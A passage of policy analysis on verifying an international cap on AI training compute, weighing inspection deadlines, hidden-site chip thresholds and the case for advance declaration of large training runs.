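For missiles, the time available to catch a violation was usually months or years, because a few extra missiles hardly changed the balance. For a training run, that time ends when the run does, because the violator can copy the model within minutes. According to Daley, catching the run after that shows what happened but comes too late to serve as a warning.

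The strictest draft meets this standard only for some sites. Scher and colleagues would give an accused government five days to explain itself and, once the council had ordered an inspection, one more day to admit inspectors. Even if a tip arrived as the run began and everyone else acted instantly, a site with more than about 4,800 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would complete 10²⁴ FLOP within those six days. Outsiders often can't find sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s, so a hidden site between these two sizes would be hard to find and could finish its run before inspectors got in. The standard is easier to meet at declared sites, provided that inspectors monitor the chips continuously and may cut the power without first asking the council.

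Not every violation is significant. A model trained with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP would resemble many that people already use. If governments fear models of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same 4,800 chips would need about 600 days to train one, which leaves ample time to respond. The best argument for a low cap is that a violator would break the law long before it had anything dangerous. But this margin narrows as algorithms improve. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, the 600 days shrink to 67 after two years. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP leaves no such margin if models of that size are already dangerous.

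Whether such an agreement is worth having depends largely on G, the gain from successful cheating. Scher and colleagues believe that everyone loses a race to superintelligence. A government that shared this belief would gain little by cheating, so even imperfect monitoring might be enough. They argue that a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the agreement's drawbacks, which they say include lost benefits from AI, the end of America's lead, leaked secrets and some danger of authoritarian abuse. They admit that governments don't yet have the political will. Dodge and Hochberg, who expect China to cheat, evidently think it would gain a great deal. Inspecting chips can't settle this disagreement, which is about what governments believe.

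Given that uncertainty, advance declaration of large runs seems the better first agreement. If it failed, neither side would have given up any training, and both would have learned how well the monitoring works. The staged plan from Scher and colleagues also has the two governments notify each other of major runs before they accept any ban. But they warn against delaying the later stages for long, because each year there are more chips to find and there may be models that are dangerous even to run.
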